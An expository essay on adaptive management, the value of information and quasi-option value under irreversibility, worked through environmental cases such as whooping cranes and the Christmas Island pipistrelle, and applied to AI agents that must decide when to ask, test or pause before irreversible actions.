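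Sceptics accept that the world is forgiving in many ways, but they want specific reasons why. One reason is locality, meaning that most actions mainly affect what is nearby and most effects fade. Physical laws are also the same everywhere, and small things often resemble large ones, so we can learn something about a nation by studying a city. Optimists think locality makes actions effectively reversible as long as nobody pushes too hard in one direction. That condition is a serious limitation because a more capable agent can push harder, so the argument from locality is strongest for weak agents in large systems.

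Sceptics and optimists also disagree about what an agent should aim for. Sceptics think that asymptotic optimality suits limited tasks but is the wrong goal for decisions that affect a whole civilisation. They would rather give an agent a good prior and have it maximise expected value, accepting that it will do badly in some imaginable worlds. Optimists object that doing well on average across imagined worlds does not explain success in the actual one. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points to human beings, whom evolution selected for gathering berries and running from lions but who can also design rockets. A purely Bayesian agent's prior can also stop it from acting. If the agent thinks that raising its left arm may send it to hell, it will never raise the arm and discover its mistake.

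Sceptics have the better case on irreversible decisions at the largest scale, where nobody can test whether warnings will come in time. The claim that "we will understand each trap before we reach it" is also circular, because it restates the assumption that the problem is learnable, unless someone says what the warnings are and how the learner will recognise them.

### The questions managers ask

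In *Governing for Learning*, Johnson and Pine propose a practical version of this check for environmental managers. Before an agency calls any programme adaptive management, it would have to answer a list of questions in writing, with a review by staff trained in decision science and a senior manager's signature. If any answer is no, the agency should consider a different method. Each question has a rough counterpart in learning theory.

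| What managers ask | What the theory assumes |
|---|---|
| Do we have legal authority and real control? | The agent's actions influence the next state |
| Does the decision recur? | The horizon is long, or there are many episodes |
| Can stakeholders agree on measurable objectives? | The reward function is fixed |
| Can we list the possible choices? | The agent knows its set of actions |
| Can scientists build plausible models and quantify the key uncertainties? | The class of hypotheses includes the true environment |
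| Can monitoring track the system and test predictions? | The agent observes states and rewards |
| Can we change later decisions in response to what we learn? | The agent's policy can depend on what it has observed |

The last question on Johnson and Pine's list covers whether a decision can be changed, but only the ability to restore the system rules out traps. An agency may be free to close a fishery at any time and still close it after the last salmon has gone. The list therefore needs a further question about whether the system could recover from the worst action under consideration.

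Johnson and Pine also distinguish kinds of uncertainty. Adaptive management suits gaps in knowledge that managers can close. It cannot remove ordinary environmental variation, and it does not suit "deep" uncertainty, where managers are unaware of what they don't know. In the theory, deep uncertainty corresponds to the case where none of the agent's hypotheses describes the true environment.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example of how badly an agent can do when its models are wrong. Suppose the agent knows that one of its two actions always has a higher loss, but takes that action for as long as its observations strictly alternate between 0 and 1, and switches permanently to the better one when the pattern breaks. If all its hypotheses are bandits, a long alternating sequence is very unlikely under each of them, so this policy has low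 regret throughout the class. But if the observations alternate forever, the agent always takes the worse action. The example is contrived, but it shows that a guarantee over a class of models doesn't cover environments outside that class.

Doremus, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem* that adaptive management makes sense only if a gap in knowledge affects the decision, managers can fill the gap in time to use the answer, and they can then adjust what they did. The law or the practical effects of the first step can make adjustment impossible. Managers may still learn across many similar cases. A permit to fill in one wetland is irreversible, for instance, but the outcome can inform the next permit. This corresponds to learning in episodes and has the same drawback, since the first wetland stays lost.

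Doremus also questions whether managers who know so little that they need adaptive management can learn fast enough to correct their mistakes. Scientists estimated that detecting how changes in farming affect water quality would take at least nine years in Chesapeake Bay and could take decades in the Gulf of Mexico. On the Colorado River, a native fish called the humpback chub recovered somewhat after experimental water releases from Glen Canyon Dam, but so much else had changed that managers could not tell whether the releases were responsible. A proof that regret eventually goes to zero is little use to managers who must decide before it does.

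Doremus thinks goals are political and should be set outside the process, since few members of the public can follow technical review meetings. Johnson and Pine instead want participants to revisit the goals, and cite the duck programme, where managers realised that the largest sustainable harvest was a poor substitute for what hunters valued. Doremus's rule makes regret easier to interpret, because changing the reward function changes the standard of success. But low regret doesn't show success if the objective is wrong, which is a reason to keep the slower loop that Williams and Brown describe.

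Even when a problem passes all these tests, Doremus would make managers show that the benefits of learning outweigh its drawbacks. Adaptive management requires more analysis and monitoring than conventional management, can prolong disputes because every decision remains provisional, and may require giving up the best short-term result. Doremus proposes that managers state their goals, set out at least a simple model with its rival hypotheses, and estimate how much better their decisions would be if they knew which hypothesis was right. Outside experts should review the analysis for large or contentious programmes. In the duck programme, researchers found that deliberately varying the harvest would speed up learning, but the most informative strategy was also the most extreme. Doremus suggests that managers may want to be more cautious about pursuing that kind of information the harder a resource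 is to replace.

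## Work out what the information is worth

Doremus asks managers to estimate how much better their decisions would be if they knew which hypothesis was right. Raiffa and Schlaifer published the standard formula for this in 1961, but adaptive programmes often skip the calculation. Runge, Converse and Lyons (2011) complain in *Which uncertainty?* that managers tend to pick an uncertainty and argue for reducing it without checking how much it matters or comparing it with others.

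### Perfect and imperfect answers

Let U(a, s) be the long-term value of action a if hypothesis s is true. A manager who has to act now takes the action with the highest average value, weighting each hypothesis by its probability. A manager who could learn the truth first would take the best action for whichever hypothesis turned out to be right. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the difference:

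EVPI = E_s[ max_a U(a, s) ] − max_a E_s[ U(a, s) ]

E_s is the average over hypotheses, and max_a gives the value of the best action. The EVPI is never negative, because the manager can always ignore the answer. It is zero if one action is best under every hypothesis.

The simplest decision table in Walters and Holling is enough to work an example.

| Policy | Present stock is best | Larger stock is best |
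|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Increase the stock as an experiment | 0.5 | 2.0 |

At even odds, the experiment is worth 1.25 on average and carrying on is worth 1.0, so a manager who must choose now should experiment. A manager who learned the truth first would get 1.0 or 2.0, each half the time, for an average of 1.5. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.25, a quarter of the long-term value of the fishery as it stands.

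Let p be the probability that the present stock is best. The experiment is worth 2 − 1.5p, which beats carrying on as long as p is below 2/3. The EVPI is 0.5p up to that point and 1 − p beyond it. It peaks at 0.33 when p = 2/3, where the two policies look equally good, rather than at p = 1/2, where the two hypotheses look equally likely. It falls to zero when the manager is certain either way.

Real studies give imperfect answers. If x is the result of a study, the expected value of sample information (EVSI) is

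EVSI = E_x[ max_a E_(s|x)[ U(a, s) ] ] − max_a E_s[ U(a, s) ]

where E_(s|x) is the average over hypotheses after Bayes' theorem has taken account of x. Suppose a study of the salmon gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever hypothesis is true, and the odds start even. Half the time it favours the present stock. The probability of that hypothesis rises to 0.8, the experiment is then worth only 0.8, and the manager carries on for 1.0. The other half of the time it favours the larger stock, and the experiment is worth 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.7. The average is 1.35, so the study is worth 0.10, less than half as much as perfect information.

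A study that was right two-thirds of the time would be worth nothing at even odds, because the manager would run the experiment whatever the result. The 80% study is also worth nothing if p starts below 1/3 or above 8/9.

These figures are the most the manager should pay for research before the experiment begins, and they don't account for what the manager loses by waiting for the results. They also exclude the value of what the manager learns from the experiment itself, which the 0.5 and the 2.0 already include.

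Advance study is worth most for actions that nobody can undo. If a failed experiment wiped out the stock, for example, its entry would be 0 instead of 0.5. At even odds, the best choice available now would be worth only 1.0, perfect information would be worth 0.5, and the 80% study would be worth 0.30, three times as much as before.

### Which uncertainty to resolve

Managers usually face several uncertainties and can't study them all. The expected value of partial information measures the worth of settling just one. The formula is the same as for sample information, but x is now the true answer to one question, with the others still open.

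Runge and his co-workers applied this to whooping cranes, an endangered bird that a partnership of agencies and charities has been reintroducing to eastern North America since 2001. Handlers in costumes raised the chicks, and many young birds learned their migration route by following an ultralight aircraft. The adults survived well but raised almost no young. By spring 2009, they had laid eggs in 41 nests, but chicks had hatched in only three, and only one nest had produced a chick that lived long enough to fly.

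In March 2009 crane experts met at the Necedah refuge in Wisconsin, where the birds nest, and listed 34 possible causes. Each expert spread 34 points over the list, and the group kept the top eight. Each expert then spread 40 points over those eight. They presented their evidence to one another and revised their scores, and the averages became the prior.

The group also drew up seven strategies. Ten experts predicted how each would perform under each hypothesis over ten years, on four measures: nesting pairs, young birds fledged, adult survival and body condition. They answered independently, discussed the answers, revised them, and did a third round by email. Runge and colleagues averaged the predictions and combined the four measures into a score from 0 to 1, with about 60% of the weight on fledging.

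Restoring meadows to provide more food had the highest expected score, 0.590. If the refuge manager could learn the true cause before choosing an action, the expected score would rise to 0.707. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) was therefore 0.117, an improvement of about 20%. Some of the most likely hypotheses contributed very little to it.

| Why the cranes fail to breed | Probability | Best strategy if true | Share of EVPI |
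|---|---|---|---|
| Black flies drive them off their nests | 29.1% | Stop salvaging eggs | 54% |
| Too little food on the refuge | 22.8% | Restore meadows | Under 1% |
| Captive rearing left them poor parents | 11.9% | Minimise disturbance | 6% |
| People disturb the nests | 10.0% | Swap in eggs closer to hatching | 32% |
| The birds are still too young | 9.4% | Restore meadows | Under 1% |
| Too little food on the refuge and elsewhere | 6.6% | Restore meadows | Under 1% |
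| Too little food in winter or on migration | 5.9% | Restore meadows | Under 1% |
| Staff take eggs that the birds had not abandoned | 4.4% | Swap in eggs closer to hatching | 8% |

Food on the refuge was the second most likely cause, but finding out whether it was the real one would have been worth almost nothing, because the manager was going to restore the meadows anyway. Disturbance was less than half as likely, but it accounted for 32% of the total value of 0.117. If disturbance was the cause, swapping eggs would score 0.740 and restoring meadows 0.363. Multiplying the difference by the 10% probability of disturbance gives 0.038.

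The table of predictions also shows which strategies the manager could learn from. Restoring meadows would score 0.373 if black flies were to blame and 0.363 if people were, so the result would hardly help the manager distinguish the two causes. If staff stopped salvaging eggs, the scores would be 0.589 and 0.168. Runge and colleagues found that this was the most informative strategy unless the refuge could measure results very precisely, in which case killing flies was. Because the strategy that looked best would reveal little, they concluded that active adaptive management would do better here than passive.

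Some of the predictions are hard to believe. The experts thought that the best response to black flies was to stop salvaging eggs, rather than to kill the flies. They also thought that the best response to disturbance was to swap eggs, even though someone has to visit the nest to do it. Runge and colleagues could not explain the first prediction or some of those that favoured swapping. They suggest that the experts may have misunderstood the questions or been tired, or that averaging may have produced the odd results by accident. The ranking depends on these entries. If, under the black fly hypothesis, ending egg salvage scored only as well as killing flies, the EVPI would drop from 0.117 to 0.069. The share due to black flies would fall to about 22%, and disturbance would rank first. Anyone who uses expert predictions this way should recompute the ranking with the strangest entries changed.

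*Value of information in natural resource management* (Williams and Johnson, 2015) found a more lopsided result for the pink-footed geese that breed on Svalbard, whose managers want a sustainable harvest and a population near 60,000. Nine models combined three accounts of survival with three of reproduction. Knowing the right model would improve results by 3.0%, knowing only the right account of survival by 2.2%, and knowing only the right account of reproduction by 0.1%. The two partial values don't add up to the total. They rarely do, although they did in the crane study.

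The value of information also depended on how many geese there were. It was lowest for small populations, where the best harvest was low under every model, and highest near the target of 60,000, where the best harvest differed most between models. An uncertainty that isn't worth resolving today may become worth resolving when the system changes.

AI agents that can question their users must also decide which information is worth getting. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the calculation to an agent that knows a traveller's past flights and can guess some of their preferences. Asking about every preference would irritate the traveller, but booking without asking could be a serious mistake. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces a benchmark, Ask2Decide, in which a person knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. For each fact, a solver computes how much worse the agent's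 plan could be without it. Some of the facts are controls that leave the best plan unchanged, so asking about one is like studying food on the crane refuge.

### How much of a budget to spend

Money spent on a trial is no longer available for acting on the result. Moore, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Two-step adaptive management for choosing between two management actions*, modelled this trade-off for a manager with a fixed budget and two actions of uncertain benefit. In the first phase the manager may try each action a few times and monitor the results. In the second, the rest of the budget goes to whichever action looks better. Compared with committing everything at once, the trials change the expected total by

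gain = EVSI + benefit of the trials themselves − (C / B) × E

where C is what the trials cost, B is the budget, and E is what the whole budget would achieve if the manager had the trial results for free.

In one of their settings the budget is 500. Each use of an action costs 5, plus 3 if the manager monitors it. The expected benefits per use are 10 for one action and 15 for the other, each with a standard deviation of 10. Spending the whole budget on the second action, without trials, gives an expected total benefit of 1,500. If the manager first tries each action three times and monitors the results, the trials cost 48. The formula then gives a total of about 1,586 if individual results vary with a standard deviation of 20. If they vary with a standard deviation of 37, the total is about 1,492, which is less than the manager would expect without the trials.

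As results get noisier, the best amount of learning at first grows, because noisy results call for more trials. But the gain from even the best-sized trial keeps falling, and once it drops below zero, the best share of the budget to spend on trials jumps from a substantial amount to nothing. Moore and colleagues found similar jumps when the budget shrinks, when monitoring gets more expensive and when one action looks much better than the other. Walters and Holling had seen a related pattern in harvest problems, where the best policy was either to ignore uncertainty or to make a fairly dramatic experiment, because small experiments lowered average performance and taught too little to make up for it.

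Managers don't need to know exactly where the best choice switches between no trial and a large one, because near that point the two give almost the same result. When monitoring had a significant cost, the best share to spend on learning was always below a third and usually below a fifth. Small projects should spend a larger share than big ones, which is a reason for several small projects to pool their trials.

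The researchers illustrated the model with the hihi, an endangered New Zealand songbird whose recovery depends on extra feeding. Managers wanted heavier nestlings at 20 days and could give the birds either sugar water or a fuller dietary supplement. Feeding sugar water takes about 1.1 hours per bird per year, and hand-feeding the supplement takes 2.1. Monitoring adds about 1.6 hours for either food. The model assumed that sugar water adds 3 grams, give or take 6, and tried 0, 3 and 6 grams for the supplement. As the budget grew from 50 to 2,000 hours, the best number of birds to include in the trial rose, but the trial's share of the budget fell. That share was nearly the same for all three guesses about the supplement.

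The standard deviations matter more. A manager who wants to seem open-minded might enter a very wide prior, under which spectacular success and disaster are both real possibilities. Moore and colleagues warn that this tends to make more experimenting look worthwhile than the manager's knowledge justifies.

### Lessons that others can use

Researchers who computed active and passive policies for the same problem often found them almost identical, which would suggest that planning to learn adds little. Moore and McCarthy (2010), in *On valuing information in adaptive-management models*, found this odd and considered two explanations. The first is that the models count a lesson only where it was learned, although people often apply it elsewhere. The second concerns the manager's objective. A manager who maximises the average result gains from a more precise estimate only if it changes the choice,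 whereas one whose objective includes the variance of the estimate gains from the precision itself.

Moore and McCarthy tested both ideas on Merri Creek in Melbourne, where managers had to choose between two ways of replanting the banks. The reward for lessons at the end of the project and the choice of objective both affected how much the active policy differed from the passive one. Monitoring was worth paying for only when the two options looked similar and the reward for learning was large. The first idea is the stronger argument for experimenting, because it adds a real benefit the model had missed. The second holds only if uncertainty is itself a problem, for example when a regulator will not approve an agent until its error rate is known to within a certain margin.

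Software agents fit the first explanation unusually well, since a company can run thousands of copies of an agent and share what one learns with all of them. If N copies face the same decision and a test is worth v to each, the test is worth N × v in total, and the company pays for it once. The 80% study was worth 0.10 to one fishery. If it cost 1.0, a single fishery should turn it down, but eleven identical fisheries should split the cost, because the study is worth 1.1 to them in total.

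N should include only the copies for which the lesson is true. A lesson about how a database program handles deletions probably holds for every customer who runs the same version, but a lesson about which tables are safe to delete may hold for only one customer. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested a system, ShareMem, that lets agents reuse experience from other people's agents. Agents did better with shared experience than with only their memories of their own users, especially where they had no relevant experience of their own. But the benefit depended on the quality of the experience and on whether the agent could see its own user's constraints, and larger pools of memories did not necessarily help.

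Copying also spreads mistakes. Suppose the experimental policy is the worse one, and a thousand copies each run their own study that is right 80% of the time. About two hundred will get the wrong answer. If they all rely on one study instead, there is a 20% chance that all thousand will get the wrong answer. The expected number of errors is the same, but a shared study can make every copy fail at once, which is much worse if the failure is permanent. Requiring a second, independent study to agree before adopting the policy cuts the chance of this shared mistake to 4%, though it also raises the chance of missing a better policy from 20% to 36%.

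The total benefit across all copies of the agent doesn't show who bears the risk. If a trial goes wrong, the customer whose database the agent experimented on bears the whole loss, while the other customers benefit from what the agent learned.

### When the true hypothesis is missing

Every formula here averages over a list of hypotheses, and the true one may not be on it. Runge and colleagues point out that if the truth is a mixture of the listed hypotheses, the EVPI is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that one of the extremes is right. They add that the EVPI may be too low if the truth is far from all of them. They know of no equivalent calculation for a hypothesis that nobody has stated.

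*Examination of multiple working hypotheses to address reproductive failure* (Barzen, Converse and colleagues, 2018) reports that when researchers later suppressed the black flies around Necedah, the cranes' probability of hatching doubled, so the experts had been right to put flies first among the causes of nest failure. But better hatching did not lead to better reproduction overall. A further round of expert judgment followed, and *Prioritizing uncertainties to improve management of a reintroduction program* (2020) reports that in 2015 the causes of the failure were still substantially uncertain.

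The remaining problem was chick survival. Thompson, Caven and colleagues (2025), in *Whooping Crane Chick Survival in the Reintroduced Eastern Migratory Population*, counted 194 chicks that hatched in the wild between 2006 and 2023, of which 36 survived to fly. The eight hypotheses of 2009 were about why nests fail, and none explained why chicks die after hatching. The seven strategies also omitted a method that managers have since used to reduce the damage from black flies. They remove eggs from early nests so that the pairs nest again once the flies have gone, which is nearly the opposite of the strategy the experts had expected to work best against flies.

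The calculation was still useful because it drew researchers' attention to a hypothesis they could test, and Barzen and his co-workers credit the experiment with exposing the limits of fly control sooner. Leaving a hypothesis off the list did little harm here, since suppressing flies for a few seasons doesn't destroy a crane population. But if an action is irreversible, the missing hypothesis might be the one under which it would be a disaster.

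A designer can at least work out how likely such a hypothesis would have to be to change the decision. In the salmon table, the designer could keep the two original hypotheses equally likely and add a third, with probability q, under which the experiment destroys the stock and is worth 0. The experiment is then worth 1.25 × (1 − q), which is better than carrying on as long as q is below 20%. If the collapse also ruined other things worth ten times as much as the fishery, the entry would be −10 instead of 0. A q of about 2.2% would then be enough to rule the experiment out, and few people could honestly say that their chance of having overlooked something is smaller than that.

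## Count the value of keeping options open and the cost of waiting

In the calculations so far, the manager could only act or carry on as before. Often a manager can also delay the irreversible action and take it later if it still looks good. Suppose a company can convert its customer records to a new format but cannot convert them back. With probability 0.7, the format works with the company's other software and the company gains 20. Otherwise it loses 30. Converting now is worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5, so it looks better than never converting.

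But other firms are already converting their records, and within a month their experience will show whether the format works. Running the old system for that month costs 2. A company that waits will convert only if the format works, so the expected value of waiting is 0.7 × 20 − 2 = 12. Converting today also has a positive expected value, but it is a mistake because waiting is worth more.

### The two-period argument

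Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made this argument about a tract of wild land, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. A planner can develop the land now, which is irreversible, or leave it wild and decide again in a second period. The planner knows what development would bring in the first period but not how valuable the land will be in the second, whether developed or wild.

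Let A be the uncertain value of acting, N the uncertain value of not acting, and c what it costs to wait for one period. For the wild land, c is the income that development would have brought in the first period. The planner's choices are then worth

act now: E[A]

wait, and learn the truth before deciding: E[max(A, N)] − c

wait, and decide later without having learned anything: max(E[A], E[N]) − c

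Quasi-option value is the extra value of not yet taking an irreversible action, because something may be learned in the meantime. In this model it is the difference between waiting with learning and waiting without it:

quasi-option value = E[max(A, N)] − max(E[A], E[N])

Like the EVPI, the quasi-option value is never negative. For the company, waiting with learning is worth 12. Waiting without learning is worth 5 − 2 = 3, since the company would convert anyway a month later. The quasi-option value is the difference, 9, which equals the expected loss that the news lets the company avoid (0.3 × 30).

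Irreversibility matters because anyone who has already acted can't use the news when it arrives. If the company could convert its records back at no cost, it would convert them today and reverse the change if the news was bad.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes quasi-option value as a shadow tax on acting now. Analysts often replace uncertain future benefits with their averages, which amounts to assuming that nobody will learn anything. An analyst who does this would value converting now at 5 and converting later at 3, and so would convert now. Subtracting a tax of 9 lowers the value of converting now to −4, which makes waiting the better choice. Fisher and Hanemann agree with their critic, the economist A. Myrick Freeman, that nobody can estimate the tax separately and then add it to an analysis. Calculating it requires a decision analysis that already allows for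 learning, and an analyst who has done that properly no longer needs the tax.

The tax has this simple form because the choice is all or nothing. *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) shows that if the planner can develop any share of the land, the correct tax on the last hectare is the expected later loss from that hectare, averaged over the outcomes in which the planner would want it back. This amount differs from the total value of learning.

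Four years later, Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, assigned figures to a partly hypothetical case. A wild relative of corn grows in the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico, and breeders hoped to use it to produce a corn that regrows every year. They assumed that preserving its habitat had a 25% chance of bringing any benefit, up to $6.82 billion, and that developing the land had a 90% chance of bringing any, up to $7 billion. The expected future benefit was $0.763 billion with preservation and $3.111 billion with development.

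The option value came to $0.328 billion. It matters even beside a gap of more than $2.3 billion, because the planner can still develop the land in the second period and would lose only the first period's income by waiting. The planner should therefore develop at once only if that income exceeds the first period's benefits from preservation by more than $0.328 billion. Fisher and Hanemann admit to "cheating" in this example, because a deliberate search had already found the plant.

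### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Freeman had argued that quasi-option value could be negative. According to Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 paper, Freeman had confused it with the net benefit of waiting, which can be negative even when quasi-option value is positive. If the company becomes more confident that the format works and raises its probability to 0.95, converting now is worth 17.5 and waiting is worth 17, so it should convert today. The quasi-option value of the month's news is still 1.5, but that is less than the 2 the company loses by waiting for it.

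| | Format works with probability 0.7 | Format works with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Convert now | 5 | 17.5 |
| Wait and learn | 12 | 17 |
| Wait without learning | 3 | 15.5 |
| Quasi-option value | 9 | 1.5 |
| Value of the month's news in the whole problem | 7 | 0 |
| Dixit–Pindyck option value | 7 | 0 |

The fifth row compares the best choice when news is coming with the best choice when it isn't. At 0.7, these are waiting, worth 12, and converting now, worth 5. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that quasi-option value is distinct from this value of information and at least as large. Quasi-option value measures what news adds for someone who will wait in any case, whereas a company with no news coming would not wait. According to Hanemann's abstract, some of the conclusions change when the planner can choose any level of development.

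The last row comes from finance. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared a decision to invest with a financial option, which gives its owner the right to buy something later at a fixed price. Their option value is what a firm gains from being able to invest now or later, compared with having to invest now or never. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, claimed that this was the same as quasi-option value. His proof subtracts one maximum from another and cancels the terms for acting now. Those terms cancel only if waiting is the best choice both with and without news. The company would wait only with news, so his proof does not apply to it.

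Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, corrected the claim by splitting the Dixit–Pindyck value into quasi-option value and the value of postponement alone. Postponement alone loses the company 2, so the total at 0.7 is 9 − 2 = 7. At 0.95 the sum would be −0.5, but the company doesn't have to use the option, so its value is zero. If conversion were getting cheaper every month, the postponement part could be positive even if the company had nothing to learn by waiting.

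*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) recommends the Dixit–Pindyck version of option value for someone who only needs a decision. When this value is positive, waiting is best. When it is zero, acting now is best if it has a positive net value, and otherwise the project is best dropped. Quasi-option value is more useful for seeing why waiting is worthwhile, because it measures the gain from learning separately from the cost of delay. A positive quasi-option value alone doesn't justify waiting, since the cost of delay may be larger.

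### Whether waiting teaches anything

So far the news arrived by itself. Now suppose that no other firm uses the new format, and the company can find out whether it works only by converting some records. Waiting then teaches nothing and is worth 3, less than the 5 from converting everything now. But the company can convert a tenth of its records first, and convert the rest if that goes well. In the good case it still gains 20 in total. In the bad case it stops after losing a tenth of 30. The trial is worth

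0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 3 = 13.1

This assumes the trial is quick and conclusive. If it takes a month, the company pays about 1.8 to keep nine tenths of the old system running, and the value drops to 11.3.

Fisher and Hanemann call learning independent when information arrives without the irreversible action, and dependent when the action itself produces the information. Expecting to learn is a reason to wait if the learning is independent, but a reason to act now, at least on a small scale, if it is dependent. The same uncertainty can therefore support opposite advice, so a designer has to ask where the information will come from before recommending a delay.

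Freeman raised dependent learning as an objection to Arrow and Fisher. Fisher and Hanemann accept the logic but doubt that it describes most conservation decisions. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. But people can study a wild plant for medicinal uses without clearing its habitat. That research takes money and planning, but it is independent learning because it doesn't require development. The Fraser River salmon are the opposite case, since managers could learn about a larger stock only by letting the stock grow.

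The amount of the action needed to produce the information matters as much. Freeman assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything. Suppose instead that the chance of learning the truth equals the share of records converted, so that a trial on a tenth of them has a 10% chance of revealing it. Ignoring delay, a trial on a share d is worth 5 + 9d(1 − d). A trial on a tenth of the records is worth only 5.81, while the best trial, on half of them, is worth 7.25. A fault that appears only under a full load is even harder to find this way, because a small trial may go well even if the fault exists.

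*Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) distinguishes waiting value, the gain from information that may arrive by itself, from testing value, the further gain from information that the action may produce. When the company can learn only from its own conversion, its waiting value is zero and the testing value of the quick, decisive trial is 13.1 − 5 = 8.1.

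Attanasi and Montesano show that the chance to learn by clearing land can lead to less clearing. Suppose that keeping a whole forest for the first period yields 0.3 less than clearing it. In the second period, keeping it brings a gain of 1 with probability 1/2 and a loss of 1.5 otherwise. There is also a 1/2 chance of learning which it will be between the two periods without clearing any land. Keeping the forest is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 = −0.05, so the best choice is to clear all of it immediately.

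Now suppose clearing adds to the chance of learning the truth, in proportion to the area cleared, up to an extra 1/3 for the whole forest. By their formulas, the best choice is then to clear 65% and keep 35%, because clearing part of the forest may show whether the rest is worth keeping. If keeping the forest cost 0.2 instead of 0.3, the owner would keep all of it when clearing taught nothing, but only 65% when clearing could reveal the truth. Testing thus tends to replace an extreme choice with a partial one. This protects part of a resource that its owner would otherwise have destroyed, but harms one that its owner would have left alone.

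Information can arrive whether or not a particular decision maker acts, but still depend on someone in the group acting. The company could wait for news only because other firms had gone first. If every firm waits for the others, no news comes and each loses 2 a month for nothing. The same could happen with copies of a software agent that share what they learn. If each copy computes that waiting for another's result is best, somebody has to assign the trial to one of them.

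### When expecting to learn does not favour caution

The prospect of learning favours keeping options open, a result economists call the irreversibility effect. It holds when the choice is all or nothing and learning does not depend on what is chosen. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) studied decision makers who can choose an amount. He compared people who have the same uncertainty today but expect to learn more or less about it before their next decision.

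The effect holds in some of Epstein's models. For example, a planner who can turn farmland into highways but not back again will pave less now if they expect more informative news later. But the effect can fail in a model of saving, where a person divides their wealth between spending in three periods. Saving keeps more options open because money spent in the first period is gone. The return on savings in the last period is uncertain, and the person may learn something about it after the first period.

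Better information has two effects on this person. It makes savings more useful, since the person can decide how much to spend in the second period knowing more about the return. But it also makes the future less worrying, which is a reason to spend more now. Which effect is larger depends on how willing the person is to accept uneven spending over time. Suppose someone has 100 to spend and does not discount the future. Savings earn no interest in the first period, and whatever is left after spending in the second will either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal odds. The person's relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly losses hurt, is 2. The person saves 71.1 in the first period if they won't learn the return before the second, and 70.3 if they will. Expecting to learn therefore leads the person to spend slightly more now, which is the irreversible choice.

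Epstein's model of a firm also gives a mixed result. The firm orders machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers after learning more about that price. Expecting to learn more can lead the firm to order more machines or fewer, depending partly on how easily workers can replace machines.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that economists have overstated the importance of the exceptions. Some conditions others had thought necessary for the effect are only sufficient, so the effect can hold without them. They also dispute the example of the firm. If workers can easily replace machines, a firm with few machines can still expand by hiring. If they can't, a firm with more machines can produce a wider range of output. In both cases, expecting to learn pushes the firm toward the more flexible position, so they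 count the example as an instance of the effect.

That redefinition is sensible, but it makes the rule much less useful in practice, because "stay flexible" no longer implies "do less now". The saving example remains an exception even for Narain and colleagues. Based on their simulations, they attribute it to unwillingness to shift spending between periods rather than to risk aversion, and they consider it a special case. It probably is a special case for a designer who simply adds up an agent's rewards over time. In practice, the effect more often fails because waiting also closes off options.

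### When waiting is irreversible

Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, study a government that can pay once to cut emissions of a pollutant that decays slowly. Acting and waiting both have consequences that are hard to reverse. The government can't get back what it spends on the equipment, which is a reason to wait and see how the pollution develops. But the pollutant that accumulates in the meantime will do damage for years, which is a reason to act early. They find that the government should cut emissions immediately when uncertainty about the stock of pollutant is large enough, but that no simple rule favours either choice when it is small.

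Conservation managers have lost species this way. The Christmas Island pipistrelle was a small bat that lived only on an Australian island in the Indian Ocean. Surveys from the mid-1990s onward recorded its decline, and researchers investigated several possible causes but did not establish which was responsible. In January 2009 they found four bats at the last known roost, and biologists urged the government to catch the remaining animals for captive breeding. The government sought further expert advice and approved the capture on 1 July. A team searched the island in August and detected a single bat, but could not catch it. Its calls were last recorded on 26 August 2009, and the International Union for Conservation of Nature declared the species extinct in 2017.

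Catching the last wild bats would have been a drastic step, and nobody knew whether the species would breed in captivity. But leaving them in the wild kept no option open. The managers could see how fast the number of bats was falling without knowing the cause, and that rate determined how long they could wait. An earlier attempt might also have failed, but it would have started with more bats.

Chadès, Tarnopolskaya and colleagues, in *A comparison of adaptive management and real options approaches for environmental decisions*, observe that conservationists tend to see uncertainty as an obstacle and may put off decisions even when the situation is urgent. How long they should collect data depends on what they lose while they wait. In *Delaying conservation actions for improved knowledge* (2009), Hedley Grantham and colleagues used a large survey of South African protea shrubs to simulate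 twenty years in which planners chose land to protect while other habitat disappeared. Surveying for more than two years before choosing rarely gave a better result, although the maps kept improving.

The company's example can include such losses. Suppose there is a probability h that the old system fails during the month of waiting and destroys the records, at a loss of 50. Waiting is then worth

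(1 − h) × 14 − 50h − 2 = 12 − 64h

which is better than converting now only if h is below about 11%. If a failure would merely remove the chance to convert, at no further loss, waiting would remain better up to h = 50%. The comparison needs an estimate of h, and a manager who treats waiting as the safe choice has in effect set it to zero.

### When an agent's pause keeps its options open

A software agent can usually stop before an irreversible step. If it asks the owner before deleting an old archive, the company pays for another day of storage but can still keep the archive or have it deleted tomorrow.

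The longer the agent pauses halfway through a conversion, the harder it becomes to finish the job or go back, because customers keep changing their records, some in the old format and some in the new. If the agent has locked a table, every program that needs the table has to wait too. The designer should therefore choose the points at which the agent may pause, and have it complete or reverse the current stage first. Waiting can also make a mistake permanent if the only backup expires in the meantime, so an agent that suspects it has made a bad change should copy the backup or extend its expiry date before waiting for advice.

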